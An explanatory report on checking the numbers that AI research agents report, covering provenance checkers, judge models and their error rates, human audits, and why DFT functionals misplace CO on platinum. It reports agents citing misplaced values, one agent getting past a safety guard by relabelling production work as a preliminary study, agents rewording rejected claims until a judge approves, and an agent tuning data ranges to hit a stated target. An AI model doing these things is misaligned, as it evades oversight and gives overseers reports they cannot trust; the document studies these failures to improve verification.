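AI agents seem to report a real value in the wrong place more often than they invent one. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers that nine AI agents had written about their own computational experiments. They labelled a sample of numbers from 18 papers by hand, using the files each agent had left behind. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 lacked support. Forty-seven of these appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six had no source there. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real but misplaced.

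One paper gave a standard deviation where it claimed to give an error. Another reported the baseline method's result as the new method's. A third presented 1.57 as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit, but the number matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A search for the value anywhere in the files accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It scores each match by

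s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of words near the number in the paper and E the set of words in the file's labels. The more words the two share, the higher the score, while long labels that overlap with everything lower it. The checker then repeats the search for up to ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and the real value scores higher than every altered one.

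In one paper, the checker certified a reported entropy of 0.8749 because it matched an entry of 0.87487 labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which human annotators labelled 78 as supported. The other seven were among the 53 numbers the annotators labelled as unsupported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted many more of the supported numbers but also 19 of the unsupported ones. The annotators were members of the research team and the sample is small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

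An estimated 57% of the numbers that the checker didn't certify in one sample, and 72% in the other, did have a proper source. Deleting all the uncertified numbers or treating them as fabricated would have done more harm than good, so a person should review them instead.

This checker has to reconstruct links that the agents never recorded. A system with identifiers records these links from the start, so code can test them more directly. Each reported number can come with a declared quantity, functional, site and coverage, which code can compare with the fields of the record. The LDA sentence would fail because its functional doesn't match the one in the record. This check works only if the declared fields match what the sentence says. The harness can ensure that they do by writing that part of the sentence from the record.

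### A correct record of a wrong calculation

A complete history does not show that the calculation was sound. In Sotoudeh's worst case, the program returned a band gap that made an insulating oxide look almost metallic. An agent could store that wrong band gap with its input file, settings and parents, cite the right identifier, and pass every test in the algorithm above.

Rerunning the steps that produced a number does little to show that the number is correct. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook in which language-model agents stored 46 numbers with links to the raw files. When the notebook's own code read the files again, all 46 came out unchanged. A separate calculation from the raw files confirmed 44 of them to high precision. The other two depended on how the analysis divided the data into segments, and the separate calculation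 matched them only to within an order of magnitude, even though their links were as good as those of the other 44.

PEN-STACK stores a weakness of one of its models alongside the number the model returns. The model predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with measurements when it used detailed data for the exact site, and only about 0.16 when it used the coarser data that is the service's default. With the coarser data, the tool still returns a prediction, but it sets the "validated" flag to false and records the reason.

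A DFT record can carry similar fields. For R5, they would record whether the self-consistency loop and the relaxation converged, how much ΔE changed at the next finer setting, whether the molecule stayed at its site, and that the run did not include a test of PBE against experiment for this question. The harness can then print "0.1078 eV" only with these conditions attached.

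## Having a second model or a person check the report

A cited record can exist, hold the right value in the right unit, and still be the wrong evidence for a claim. Code can't always detect this, because the check requires understanding what the claim and the record mean. A judge model or a person can do that check.

### Questions that code can't settle

| Question | Example | What code can confirm |
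|---|---|---|
| Is the cited source a sensible origin for the setting? | The agent sets the slab to 4 layers and cites a record that holds a 4, but that 4 is the number of surface atoms per CO molecule | The record exists and the value matches |
| Does the stated reason fit the study? | The agent reuses the k-point mesh from bulk platinum "because the surface behaves the same way" | The agent gave a reason, and the mesh matches the bulk run |
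| Does the conclusion follow? | "CO prefers the hollow because it can bond to three platinum atoms there", based on two total energies | The sign and size of ΔE |

In DREAMS, the judge model considers such questions after code has matched the cited values. It applies different rules to settings that the agent took from an earlier result, fixed without a source, or varied on purpose. An unusual cutoff can therefore pass in a convergence test but fail in a production run. According to the University of Michigan page, the judge caught real mistakes during development, including one where the agent cited an input file for a value that only the output file could supply.

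The analysis after a calculation can also contain errors of this kind. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that had to group genes by common ancestry but grouped them by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. A later audit found that this undermined the conclusion of that round of the study. The program had run without a fault, and comparing the reported numbers with the recorded ones would not have exposed the mistake.

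### How often the DREAMS judge is wrong

The DREAMS developers tested their judge on 145 cases modelled on real runs, including the platinum study. Of these, 62 were legitimate and 83 contained a planted defect. The defects included invented numbers, some of them passed through a calculator step to obtain a genuine record, settings borrowed from unrelated calculations, and chemically wrong values with a confident explanation.

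Five models judged every case three times, and the majority verdict counted. A warning counted as a flag, as did an outright rejection.

| Judge model | Bad cases approved, out of 83 | Good cases flagged, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 |

Fable 5 was the most balanced and Sonnet 4.6 the strictest. The two models not shown stayed within these ranges.

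Taking a majority of three verdicts reduces random errors. If a judge gets a case wrong with probability p each time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the judge misreads a case the same way every time, all three verdicts are wrong. Many of the remaining errors are probably of this kind, so more votes from the same model may not help much.

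Error rates are likely to be higher on new cases. The developers wrote the cases and read every disagreement by hand, often concluding that the judge was right and the case had an accidental flaw. They also tuned the judge's instructions on these cases, keeping a change only if it fixed the cases it was meant for without causing errors on the legitimate ones. A fairer test would use cases that nobody had consulted during the tuning.

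The judge is fairly cheap to run. In one DREAMS run, it used 515,887 of about 4.99 million tokens, or 10%.

### What the error rates mean for a reviewer's time

More than half of the test cases were bad. In ordinary use, the share should be much lower, which changes how far a reviewer can rely on a flag. If b is the share of claims that are bad, d the share of bad claims that the judge flags and f the share of good claims that it flags, then

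share of flags that are right = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

Suppose 5% of claims are bad. For Fable 5, d is 80/83 and f is 1/62. For Sonnet 4.6, they are 82/83 and 10/62. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 of them bad, one would expect:

| | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Good claims flagged | 15.3 | 153.2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 76% | 24% |
| Bad claims approved | 1.8 | 0.6 |
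| Bad claims among those approved | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, checking Fable 5's flags takes about 11 hours and checking Sonnet 4.6's takes about 34. In the extra 23 hours, the reviewer catches 1.2 more bad claims. That may be worthwhile if a wrong number would lead to months of laboratory experiments, but hardly for routine screening. A reviewer who finds three out of four flags to be false may also start to dismiss them unread.

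A flag is less likely to be right when bad claims are rarer. If 1% of claims are bad, 38% of Fable 5's flags are right, compared with 6% of Sonnet 4.6's. The figures for Fable 5 are quite uncertain, because one false flag in 62 cases is compatible with a true false-flag rate of almost 9%. At that rate, and with 5% of claims bad, only about 37% of its flags would be right.

The calculation assumes that the agent submits each claim once. If the agent can reword a rejected claim and try again, with an independent 3.6% chance of approval each time, a bad claim has a 17% chance of passing within five attempts. Agents do try this. For example, the DREAMS agent once got past a safety guard by relabelling production work as a preliminary study. The harness should therefore show the reviewer every rejected version along with the approved one.

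### Finding errors in whole papers

The DREAMS judge evaluates one claim at a time and is given the evidence for it. A model that reviews a finished paper must first find the suspicious claim, and early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, and tested ten models on it.

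The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 15 flags that didn't match for each one that did. Some of those could have pointed to real errors that nobody had reported, but Son and colleagues found only one such case when experts examined a few of the papers closely. The models rarely found the same error again over eight runs.

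That one case came from a materials paper, where Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a surface area was in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small. In the same paper, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, 0.2 M and 0.006 to 0.016 M. The higher value described the acid before mixing, and the lower range described the final mixture. A judge could make the same mistake with a DREAMS report if it compared a provisional cutoff with the final one.

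Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used the 26 mathematics and computer-science papers in SPOT that have errors in equations or proofs. These papers contain 29 such errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections, examines each in depth and merges the findings, found 89.7% with the same model. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because this test used only some of SPOT's papers and its grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The test also didn't count false flags.

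False flags are still a problem in practice. Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before two computer-science conferences, and over 90% of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. But only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues also explain that running a model more often is a poor remedy, because if each pass raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, a person has to read about 100 issues to find one such error.

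Finding a faulty formula may also be easier than noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested several review systems on papers with inserted errors. One found 47.3% of the altered mathematical symbols, another found 19.6% of the false claims, and a third found 10.0% of the errors in reasoning. Some systems report only their five to ten most important comments per paper, which lowers their scores.

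### Judges that share the agent's blind spots

A judge model can approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to grade those of other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen that answer too. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

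This matters for DREAMS because the published system runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the judges named in the test are also Claude models. If the agent picks a coarse k-point mesh because the literature often uses one, a related judge may accept that reason. The test doesn't measure this risk well because its errors were planted. A better test would use mistakes the agent made on its own.

A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose each judge approves 3.6% of bad claims, and a claim passes only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, 0.13% of bad claims pass. If the second judge instead approves half of the bad claims that the first wrongly approved, 1.8% pass, about 14 times as many. A second judge also wrongly flags some good claims that the first would have approved.

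There is only weak evidence that choosing a judge from another company reduces shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured these among judges that chose the better of two answers, and found judges from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. More accurate judges weren't necessarily more independent either. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was significant when each judge's vote was treated as a separate observation, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. If five judges vote on 100 items, their 500 votes may provide little more evidence than 100 independent votes.

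A different type of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster at scoring texts against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters could each explain part of this, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

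### Giving the checker the raw files

If a second model isn't reliably independent of the first, giving the checker different evidence may help more than using a different model. A judge that reads only the finished report sees only what the agent included. In the platinum case, the agent may report that CO stayed on top of an atom during the relaxation, when only the final coordinates in the output file show that it moved into the hollow.

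In the study by Luo and colleagues, access to logs and code helped the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detect selective reporting and three other kinds of flaw. Across all four, it flagged 47.0% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones when given only the paper, which is close to guessing. When also given the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. Half of the projects in the study were flawed. If only 5% were, 12% of its flags would be correct with the logs and code, and 5% with the paper alone, which is no better than picking projects at random.

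Queen and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model. They took 50 claims from a report by their agent and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find the altered claims. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right (P) with the share of altered claims found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The judge scored 0.965 when it could read the full record of the research and 0.268 when it had only the report. Here too, half of the claims were bad. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the judge would wrongly flag 3.5% of good claims. With the same error rates, if only 5% of claims were bad, about 59% of its flags would be right.

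How well a judge can check a report also depends on how the files are organised. The same judge did worse on the records of two other agents, where the evidence was harder to find. One altered report gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits detected the change, because the summary of the data set pointed to another file that held the true value. This is another reason to keep linked provenance records.

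A judge should also name the file and line behind each verdict, because it can reach a correct verdict on irrelevant evidence. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, judge a claim about how nerve cells die, once with unaltered search results and once with results slightly altered by hardware faults. The model correctly judged the claim as supported both times, but each time it cited a sentence that didn't support the claim, one about how cells digest their own parts and the other about the size of microbes.

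The judge can't use the raw files to check something the calculation never tested. For a magnetic oxide, it can ask for a descent probe, but it can't infer the probe's result from the files.

### People with an audit assistant

Queen and colleagues also tested whether such a judge helps people. They had a paper written about their agent's work on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then inserted 36 errors that contradicted the code or logs. They left out errors that were obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available.

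Eight people took part, randomly split into two groups of four, and each person had an hour. One group had the paper and the code. The other also had the full research record and an audit assistant, a language model that could search the record and answer questions about it but not change it.

| Average per person | Paper and code | With record and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
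| Different inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The group with the assistant reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error. The other group reported 21, one of which matched. The remaining reports could still be correct, since the paper may have contained errors that nobody had inserted.

The 14-fold difference in errors found is very uncertain. The four people in the group without the assistant found one inserted error in total, so finding a second would have halved the ratio. The study also can't show whether the record or the AI help made the difference, because the group with only the paper and code was not allowed to use AI tools. A third group, with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding assistant, would have helped separate the two effects.

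People still had to judge what the assistant told them. When it reported a statistical inconsistency, one participant pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the numbers, and the assistant withdrew the objection. An automatic system would have forwarded the mistaken objection.

Even with the assistant, the average participant found only about a tenth of the inserted errors in an hour. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the claims that a decision depends on. For the platinum report, the reviewer should open the two output files used to calculate ΔE and check the molecule's final position in each before reading the agent's explanation.

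## Whether a correct calculation gives a true answer

A report on the platinum case can pass every check described so far and still give the wrong binding site, because PBE favours the fcc hollow for CO, while experiments find CO on top of a platinum atom. The error comes from the functional, so inspecting the files, records and units can't reveal it.

### What experiments find on platinum

Feibelman and colleagues reviewed the measurements alongside their own calculations. In an electron-diffraction study at 160 K, with one CO molecule for every three surface atoms, about 88% of the molecules stood on top of an atom and 12% bridged two. An infrared study found the top site to be about 0.06 eV lower in energy than the bridge site and detected no signal from molecules in hollows. Microscope images taken at 4 K showed molecules in two kinds of site. Later simulations of such images identified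 these as top and bridge sites.

Most earlier DFT publications had also reported or assumed the top site. Feibelman and colleagues think these calculations probably agreed with experiment because they used basis sets that were too inflexible or surface models that were too small. In one of the calculations, on a film two atoms thick, the top site was more stable by 0.24 eV. A poorly converged calculation can therefore give the true answer, and improving its settings can make the answer wrong.

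Feibelman and colleagues looked for other explanations, including stray platinum atoms on the surface, hydrogen beneath it, relativistic effects and magnetism, but none removed the conflict. Vibrations also have little effect. Even at absolute zero a molecule keeps some vibrational energy, which is 0.022 eV higher at the top site. At room temperature, entropy favors the top site by about 0.025 eV, which offsets this difference.

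They left open the possibility that the calculated energies were right and an unknown barrier kept CO from ever reaching the hollows. More accurate methods have since made this less likely, because they give the top site a lower energy without assuming a barrier.

### Why common functionals share the error

When CO binds to a metal, it gives some electrons to the metal and takes others back into an empty orbital called π*. LDA, PBE and similar functionals are called semilocal because they use only the electron density at each point and how it varies nearby. Cao, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Many-Body Simulations of Catalytic Metal Surfaces*, explain that these functionals place the π* orbital too low in energy, so too much charge flows back from the metal. This favours sites where the molecule touches several metal atoms. Their calculations were for copper, where semilocal functionals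 produce the same error.

Agreement among such functionals is therefore weak evidence that their answer is true. In *Site preference of CO chemisorbed on Pt(1 1 1)*, Gil, Clotet and colleagues found that the hollow site was favoured with every functional they tried, on both small platinum clusters and repeating slabs.

The shared error also means that an analysis of the charges can't confirm that real CO prefers the hollow. Wang and colleagues found with each of their three functionals that CO in the hollow takes up 0.15 to 0.18 more electrons than CO on top, and they offer this as the physical reason for the preference. But the functionals overestimate this transfer, so the analysis explains only why the functionals favour the hollow.

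A functional that predicts the wrong adsorption site can still be accurate for other quantities. *Vibrational Recognition of Adsorption Sites for Carbon Monoxide* (2007) reports calculations that favoured the hollow site but gave the vibration frequency of the C–O bond within 2% of measurement at every site. In the calculations by Feibelman and colleagues, this frequency is 2140 cm⁻¹ on top, 1926 at the bridge and 1832 in the hollow. The gap between top and bridge is about five times a 2% error. A user with a measured infrared spectrum can therefore identify the site by comparing the spectrum with the calculated frequencies, even when the functional's energies favour the wrong site.

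The reverse happens on copper. Using the functional BEEF-vdW, *Multiple Adsorption of CO Molecules on Transition Metal Substitutional Impurities* (2025) reports a binding energy of 0.49 eV for CO on the Cu(111) surface, which matches the experimental estimate. But the calculation puts the molecule in a hollow between copper atoms, when it actually sits on top of one. Anyone who claims a method is accurate therefore has to say which quantity they mean.

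### What the BEEF-vdW ensemble measures

BEEF-vdW is a generalised gradient approximation (GGA), like PBE, with an added term for the weak long-range attraction between atoms. Its developers fitted its coefficients to reference data. The fit gives a best set of coefficients and a probability distribution over other sets. This distribution is wide enough that the spread in the other sets' predictions is about as large as BEEF-vdW's errors on the fitting data.

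To use this ensemble, the program first runs an ordinary calculation with the best set. It then draws thousands of other sets and recalculates the energy with each, always from the same electron density, which adds almost no cost. For the site preference, draw i gives

ΔEᵢ = ΔE₀ + Σₘ δaₘᵢ Δxₘ

where ΔE₀ is the result with the best set, δaₘᵢ is the change in coefficient m, and Δxₘ is the difference between the two sites in the term that this coefficient multiplies.

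DREAMS obtained a mean of −0.12 eV and the human expert −0.13 eV, both with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, so both means are more than ten standard deviations from zero. Despite the minus signs, both values favour the hollow site, as do other calculations with BEEF-vdW. Wang and colleagues conclude that the preference for the hollow site holds at the GGA level, and that calculations at this level are unlikely to match experiment fully.

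The formula suggests one reason for the narrow spread. Changing a coefficient shifts the energy at both sites, and only the difference between the shifts counts. If a term has nearly the same size at both, even a large change in its coefficient hardly moves ΔE. The other reason is that all the draws share one electron density and one general form, so none of them can correct the misplaced π* orbital. The result of each draw can be written as

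ΔEᵢ = ΔE_true + b + eᵢ

where b is the error common to all the draws and eᵢ is the part that varies. The standard deviation measures only the variation in eᵢ, and drawing more functionals does nothing to reduce b. Since the true preference is for the top site, b has to be larger than 0.12 eV, or more than twelve standard deviations.

The ensemble's spread looks too narrow even as a guide to other GGAs. Feibelman and colleagues, using the same code and coverage, obtained a hollow preference of 0.24 eV with PBE and 0.16 eV with RPBE, a revision of PBE. The difference is eight times the ensemble's standard deviation. Numerical settings may matter as much as the spread, since Wang and colleagues suggest that a looser self-consistency tolerance and wider smearing could explain the 0.01 eV difference between DREAMS's result and the expert's.

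The functional's record against experiment is a better guide to its error. Shi and Berkelbach (2026), in *Practical and accurate density functionals for transition-metal heterogeneous catalysis*, compared BEEF-vdW with 39 measured adsorption energies and found a mean error of 18.8 kJ/mol, or 0.19 eV. Some of this error cancels when comparing two sites on the same metal, but it would be unsafe to assume that 95% of it does.

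### Agreement between codes

Two DFT programs that use the same functional should give the same answer. How closely they do is a matter of precision, while accuracy is agreement with nature. Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, measured precision for 15 codes and 40 sets of pseudopotentials or basis functions. Each calculated how the energy of 71 elemental crystals changes with volume, using PBE. For two codes a and b, the measure is

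Δ = √( ∫ [E_a(V) − E_b(V)]² dV / (V₂ − V₁) )

where V₁ and V₂ are 6% below and 6% above the equilibrium volume, and the lowest points of both curves are set to zero. Recent codes and pseudopotentials mostly differed by about 1 meV per atom or less, which is comparable to the disagreement between high-precision experiments.

In *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations via reproducible and universal workflows*, Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 960 crystals, ten for each of 96 elements, including oxides. They compared nine approaches based on pseudopotentials with reference results from two codes that treat all the electrons explicitly. The main measure, ε, divides the difference between two energy curves by how much the energy varies along them. Without this division, soft crystals would always seem to agree well, because their curves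 are nearly flat. A value up to 0.06 counts as excellent agreement and up to 0.20 as good.

Both studies test bulk crystals, so good scores don't guarantee that two codes will agree on a small energy difference at a surface. Feibelman and colleagues compared codes directly for CO on platinum, using PW91, a functional similar to PBE. With one CO molecule per four surface atoms, VASP gave a preference for the hollow site of 0.13 or 0.18 eV, depending on how it treated the inner electrons, while Dacapo gave 0.23 eV. With one molecule per three surface atoms, an all-electron code gave 0.10 eV and Dacapo again gave 0.23 eV.

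Modern calculations with PBE are somewhat closer together. DREAMS obtained 0.108 eV, Xia and colleagues obtained 0.165 eV, and *CO adsorption on Pt(111) studied by periodic coupled cluster theory* (Carbone, Irmler and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.12 eV. A second code can therefore show that the third decimal in "0.108 eV" means little. But all these calculations favor the hollow site, and adding more codes would only confirm what the functional predicts.

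### Which outside check exposes which error

The table lists the outside checks roughly in order of effort.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reference system with a known answer | Faults in the set-up, units or sign, and functional errors that also affect the reference | Errors specific to the new system |
| A second code with the same functional | Programming errors and poor pseudopotentials | Errors in the functional, or in a structure that both codes read |
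| A second functional or a higher-level method | Dependence on the functional | Errors that both methods share |
| Experiment | Any error that changes the measured quantity | Errors that happen to cancel |

The reference system has to be one that the method could plausibly get wrong. On palladium, CO sits in hollows, and GGA calculations put it there. But functionals biased towards hollows will pass that test whether or not they can be trusted on platinum. Copper is a better choice because experiments find CO directly above the copper atoms, so the test exposes the bias.

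For metals without good measurements, *Benchmark Database of Transition Metal Surface and Adsorption Energies* (Schmidt, 2018) provides 200 adsorption energies from a higher-level method. The errors of standard functionals relative to these values depended strongly on the functional, the surface and the reaction, so an average error may be a poor estimate of the error in a single case.

A second functional helps most if it is a different type from the first. Hybrid functionals replace part of the approximate exchange energy with an exact expression. In *CO adsorption on the Pt(111) surface*, PW91 favoured the hollow site by 0.0037 hartree (0.10 eV), while the hybrid B3LYP favoured the top site. But Shi and Berkelbach cite a broader analysis in which standard hybrids still fail on platinum. Disagreement between two functionals shows that the answer depends on the functional, but not which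 one is right.

Checking several quantities at once makes a lucky match less likely. Schimka, Harl and colleagues report in *Accurate surface and adsorption energies from many-body perturbation theory* that adjusting a semilocal functional can improve either the adsorption energies or the energy of the bare surface, but always worsens the other.

Higher-level methods treat the interaction between electrons more directly but require much more computation. The random-phase approximation (RPA) calculates it from how electrons respond collectively to a disturbance. Diffusion Monte Carlo samples the many-electron wavefunction at random, and coupled-cluster theory builds that wavefunction from excitations of a few electrons at a time. The table also includes a hybrid that Shi and Berkelbach designed for metal surfaces, and CIDER26SS, a machine-learned functional described in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation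 functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026).

| Method | Preferred site | Margin over the other site |
|---|---|---|
| PBE, Carbone and colleagues | fcc hollow | 0.12 eV |
| New hybrid, Shi and Berkelbach | Top | 0.006 eV |
| RPA, two calculations | Top | 0.08 eV; at least 0.16 eV |
| CIDER26SS | Top | 0.11 eV |
| Diffusion Monte Carlo, two calculations | Top | About 0.25 eV; about 0.76 eV |
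| Coupled cluster, Carbone and colleagues | Top | 0.41 ± 0.29 eV |

All the methods below PBE predict the top site, but their margins differ widely. Several are weak evidence on their own. The coupled-cluster value is the difference between two much larger contributions, 1.62 eV for the top site and 1.21 eV for the hollow, and its error range extends almost to zero. It also comes from a slab of only two layers, though PBE gave the same site preference with two layers as with four.

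The new hybrid's margin of 0.006 eV is far smaller than its mean error of 0.18 eV on the 39 measured adsorption energies. Its success also depends on a compromise, in which Shi and Berkelbach keep the electron density from BEEF-vdW and calculate only the energy with the hybrid. An ordinary hybrid raises the π* orbital, which weakens binding in the hollow, but it also draws charge closer to the metal atoms, which reduces repulsion there and strengthens the binding again. Keeping the BEEF-vdW density avoids the second effect. The calculation takes about 20 times as much computation as one with BEEF-vdW, which is still little for a hybrid.

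The case for the top site therefore rests on the experiments, with support from methods that have different weaknesses. But published comparisons use different experimental values for the adsorption energy. CIDER26SS gives −1.23 eV on the top site, within the measured range of −1.28 to −1.20 eV that its developers cite. Carbone and colleagues note that other work compares with measurements of about 1.43 to 1.71 eV (they count binding as positive). An agent could make the same calculation look good or bad by choosing between these ranges, so it should state which measurement it used, the coverage and any correction for vibrations.

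### Machine-learned force fields in place of DFT

Agents increasingly have access to machine-learned force fields, also called interatomic potentials. These are models trained on DFT results that predict the energy of a structure, and the forces on its atoms, in a small fraction of the time. The total error of such a model has two parts:

E_model − E_real = (E_model − E_DFT) + (E_DFT − E_real)

The first part measures how closely the model reproduces DFT, and the second measures how closely DFT describes nature. Errors in the two can cancel. Suppose the real ΔE on platinum is −0.11 eV, as CIDER26SS predicts, and PBE gives +0.11 eV. A model trained on PBE that returns zero is then closer to the truth than PBE, but only because it reproduced PBE inaccurately.

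Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis*, keep agreement with PBE separate from agreement with experiment. They tested 18 models trained on PBE data against PBE calculations. For CO on platinum and copper, a model passes if it reproduces the adsorption site that PBE predicts, even though experiments find a different one. The models often failed this test.

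The three best models had average errors of 7.8%, 8.5% and 11.6% across all the tests, relative to the average size of the DFT values. That is accurate enough for many purposes but may not be for choosing a site. PBE gives a binding energy of about 1.7 eV for CO on platinum, and 8% of that is 0.14 eV, slightly more than the difference between the sites. A model can get the site right only if its errors at the two sites largely cancel.

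A high rank on general benchmarks is little help in choosing a model. Peuch and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on Matbench Discovery, a widely used test for materials, and scores on their own benchmark. PET-OAM-XL, one of the leaders on Matbench Discovery, did comparatively poorly on theirs because it described molecules on surfaces less accurately. The main scores come from structures already relaxed with DFT. An agent that relaxes structures with the model itself may introduce further errors.

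A practical check is to recalculate the model's final structures for both sites with the method that supplied its training data. If the results agree, the answer is about as good as that method and has the same bias. Training on data from a more accurate method can remove the bias. In *Combining Machine Learning and Many-Body Calculations* (2022), a force field trained on RPA results gave the correct CO site on rhodium, and its adsorption and surface energies agreed well with experiment. The provenance record should therefore name the model, its version and the functional behind its training data. Calling the output "a DFT result" hides the model's error relative to DFT.

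### How to word the answer

An answer should give the method, the main settings and the quantity computed, then the known error, and only then any claim about the material. Each kind of sentence needs its own evidence:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "With PBE, CO is 0.108 eV lower in energy in the fcc hollow than on top." | The recorded tool result |
| "GGA functionals favour the hollow." | Results from several such functionals |
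| "At low temperature, CO sits on top of a platinum atom." | Measurements |
| "CO prefers the hollow on platinum." | None would do, since the measurements contradict it |

Even careful developers can slip from saying what a calculation predicts to saying what is true. The DREAMS paper says plainly that GGA results are unlikely to match experiment, and the question DREAMS answered correctly was about functionals. But on their project page, Wang and colleagues write that they checked whether DREAMS had reached "the right answer for the right physical reason", without mentioning that experiments find CO on top.

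A complete answer for the platinum case could read:

> With PBE in Quantum ESPRESSO (95 Ry cutoff, one CO per four surface atoms), CO is 0.11 eV more stable in the fcc hollow than on top. For CO on platinum, PBE is known to overestimate the stability of hollow sites by more than this difference. Low-temperature experiments find CO on top, so this result should not be used to predict where CO binds on a real surface.

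It is better to write that the BEEF-vdW ensemble gives a preference of 0.12 eV for the hollow site, with a spread of 0.01 eV, and that this spread leaves out errors common to all members of the ensemble. Writing only "0.12 ± 0.01 eV" suggests that the true value is close to 0.12 eV.

For a new alloy there may be no experiment to cite, but the direction of the known error still helps. If PBE favors the hollow site for CO by 0.05 eV, the agent should say that the calculation doesn't settle the site, because the functional's bias toward hollow sites could account for the whole preference. If PBE favors the top site by the same amount, that bias can't explain the result, and the agent can state the top site with more confidence.

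## Measuring how often a system gets it wrong

All the checks so far apply to one answer at a time. A group that plans to rely on an agent for hundreds of calculations also needs to know how often its answers are wrong and how many wrong answers get past the checks. Published tests give some idea of both, but many measure only part of what matters.

### What to score

A test can score the final number, the input that ran, the intermediate files, whether the report matches those files, and whether the agent declines to answer when no result exists. The table shows five possible runs on the platinum question. The reference answer is the human expert's PBE value, 0.108 eV.

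| Run | Final number | Executed input | Intermediate files | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound PBE calculation | Right | Right | Complete | Faithful |
| Failed job, value recalled from a paper | Right | Right | No energy | False |
| Coarse settings whose errors cancel | Right | Too coarse | Convergence tests failed | Faithful |
| Sound PBE calculation, reported as LDA | Right | Right | Complete | False |
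| Failed job, reported as "not determined" | None | Right | No energy | Faithful |

A test that scores only the final number passes the first four runs and fails the fifth, even though "not determined" is the correct answer after a failed job. The third run resembles the DREAMS run with its checks switched off.

### Right numbers without the right calculation

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called AutoMat. One task, for example, involves a neural network that predicts which phases an alloy forms. The published claim is that the network's accuracy is about 0.89 on test samples with temperatures between 1250 and 1450.

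To check this, the agent had to find the temperature among 35 columns of scaled data and convert the two limits. The temperature T is in the last column, and a scaled value x converts to

T = 1041x + 850

so the window runs from x = 0.384 to x = 0.576. The agent picked column 18 instead, tried several ranges, and kept the combination that brought the accuracy closest to 0.89. It reported 0.8894.

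The judge model gave the run five out of five for the accuracy of its result, three for its method and two for scientific rigour. The overall score was four, which counts as a success. But the run shows only that the network reaches 0.89 on some subset of the data, which isn't what was claimed. If a run was executed with a wrong input, it should fail outright, even if the resulting number is good.

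The agent could tune its answer because the task stated the target. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims when it could read each paper and its files but couldn't run anything. Scoring only the final answer could have given it up to 86%, far more than the 53% the best agent earned by doing the calculations.

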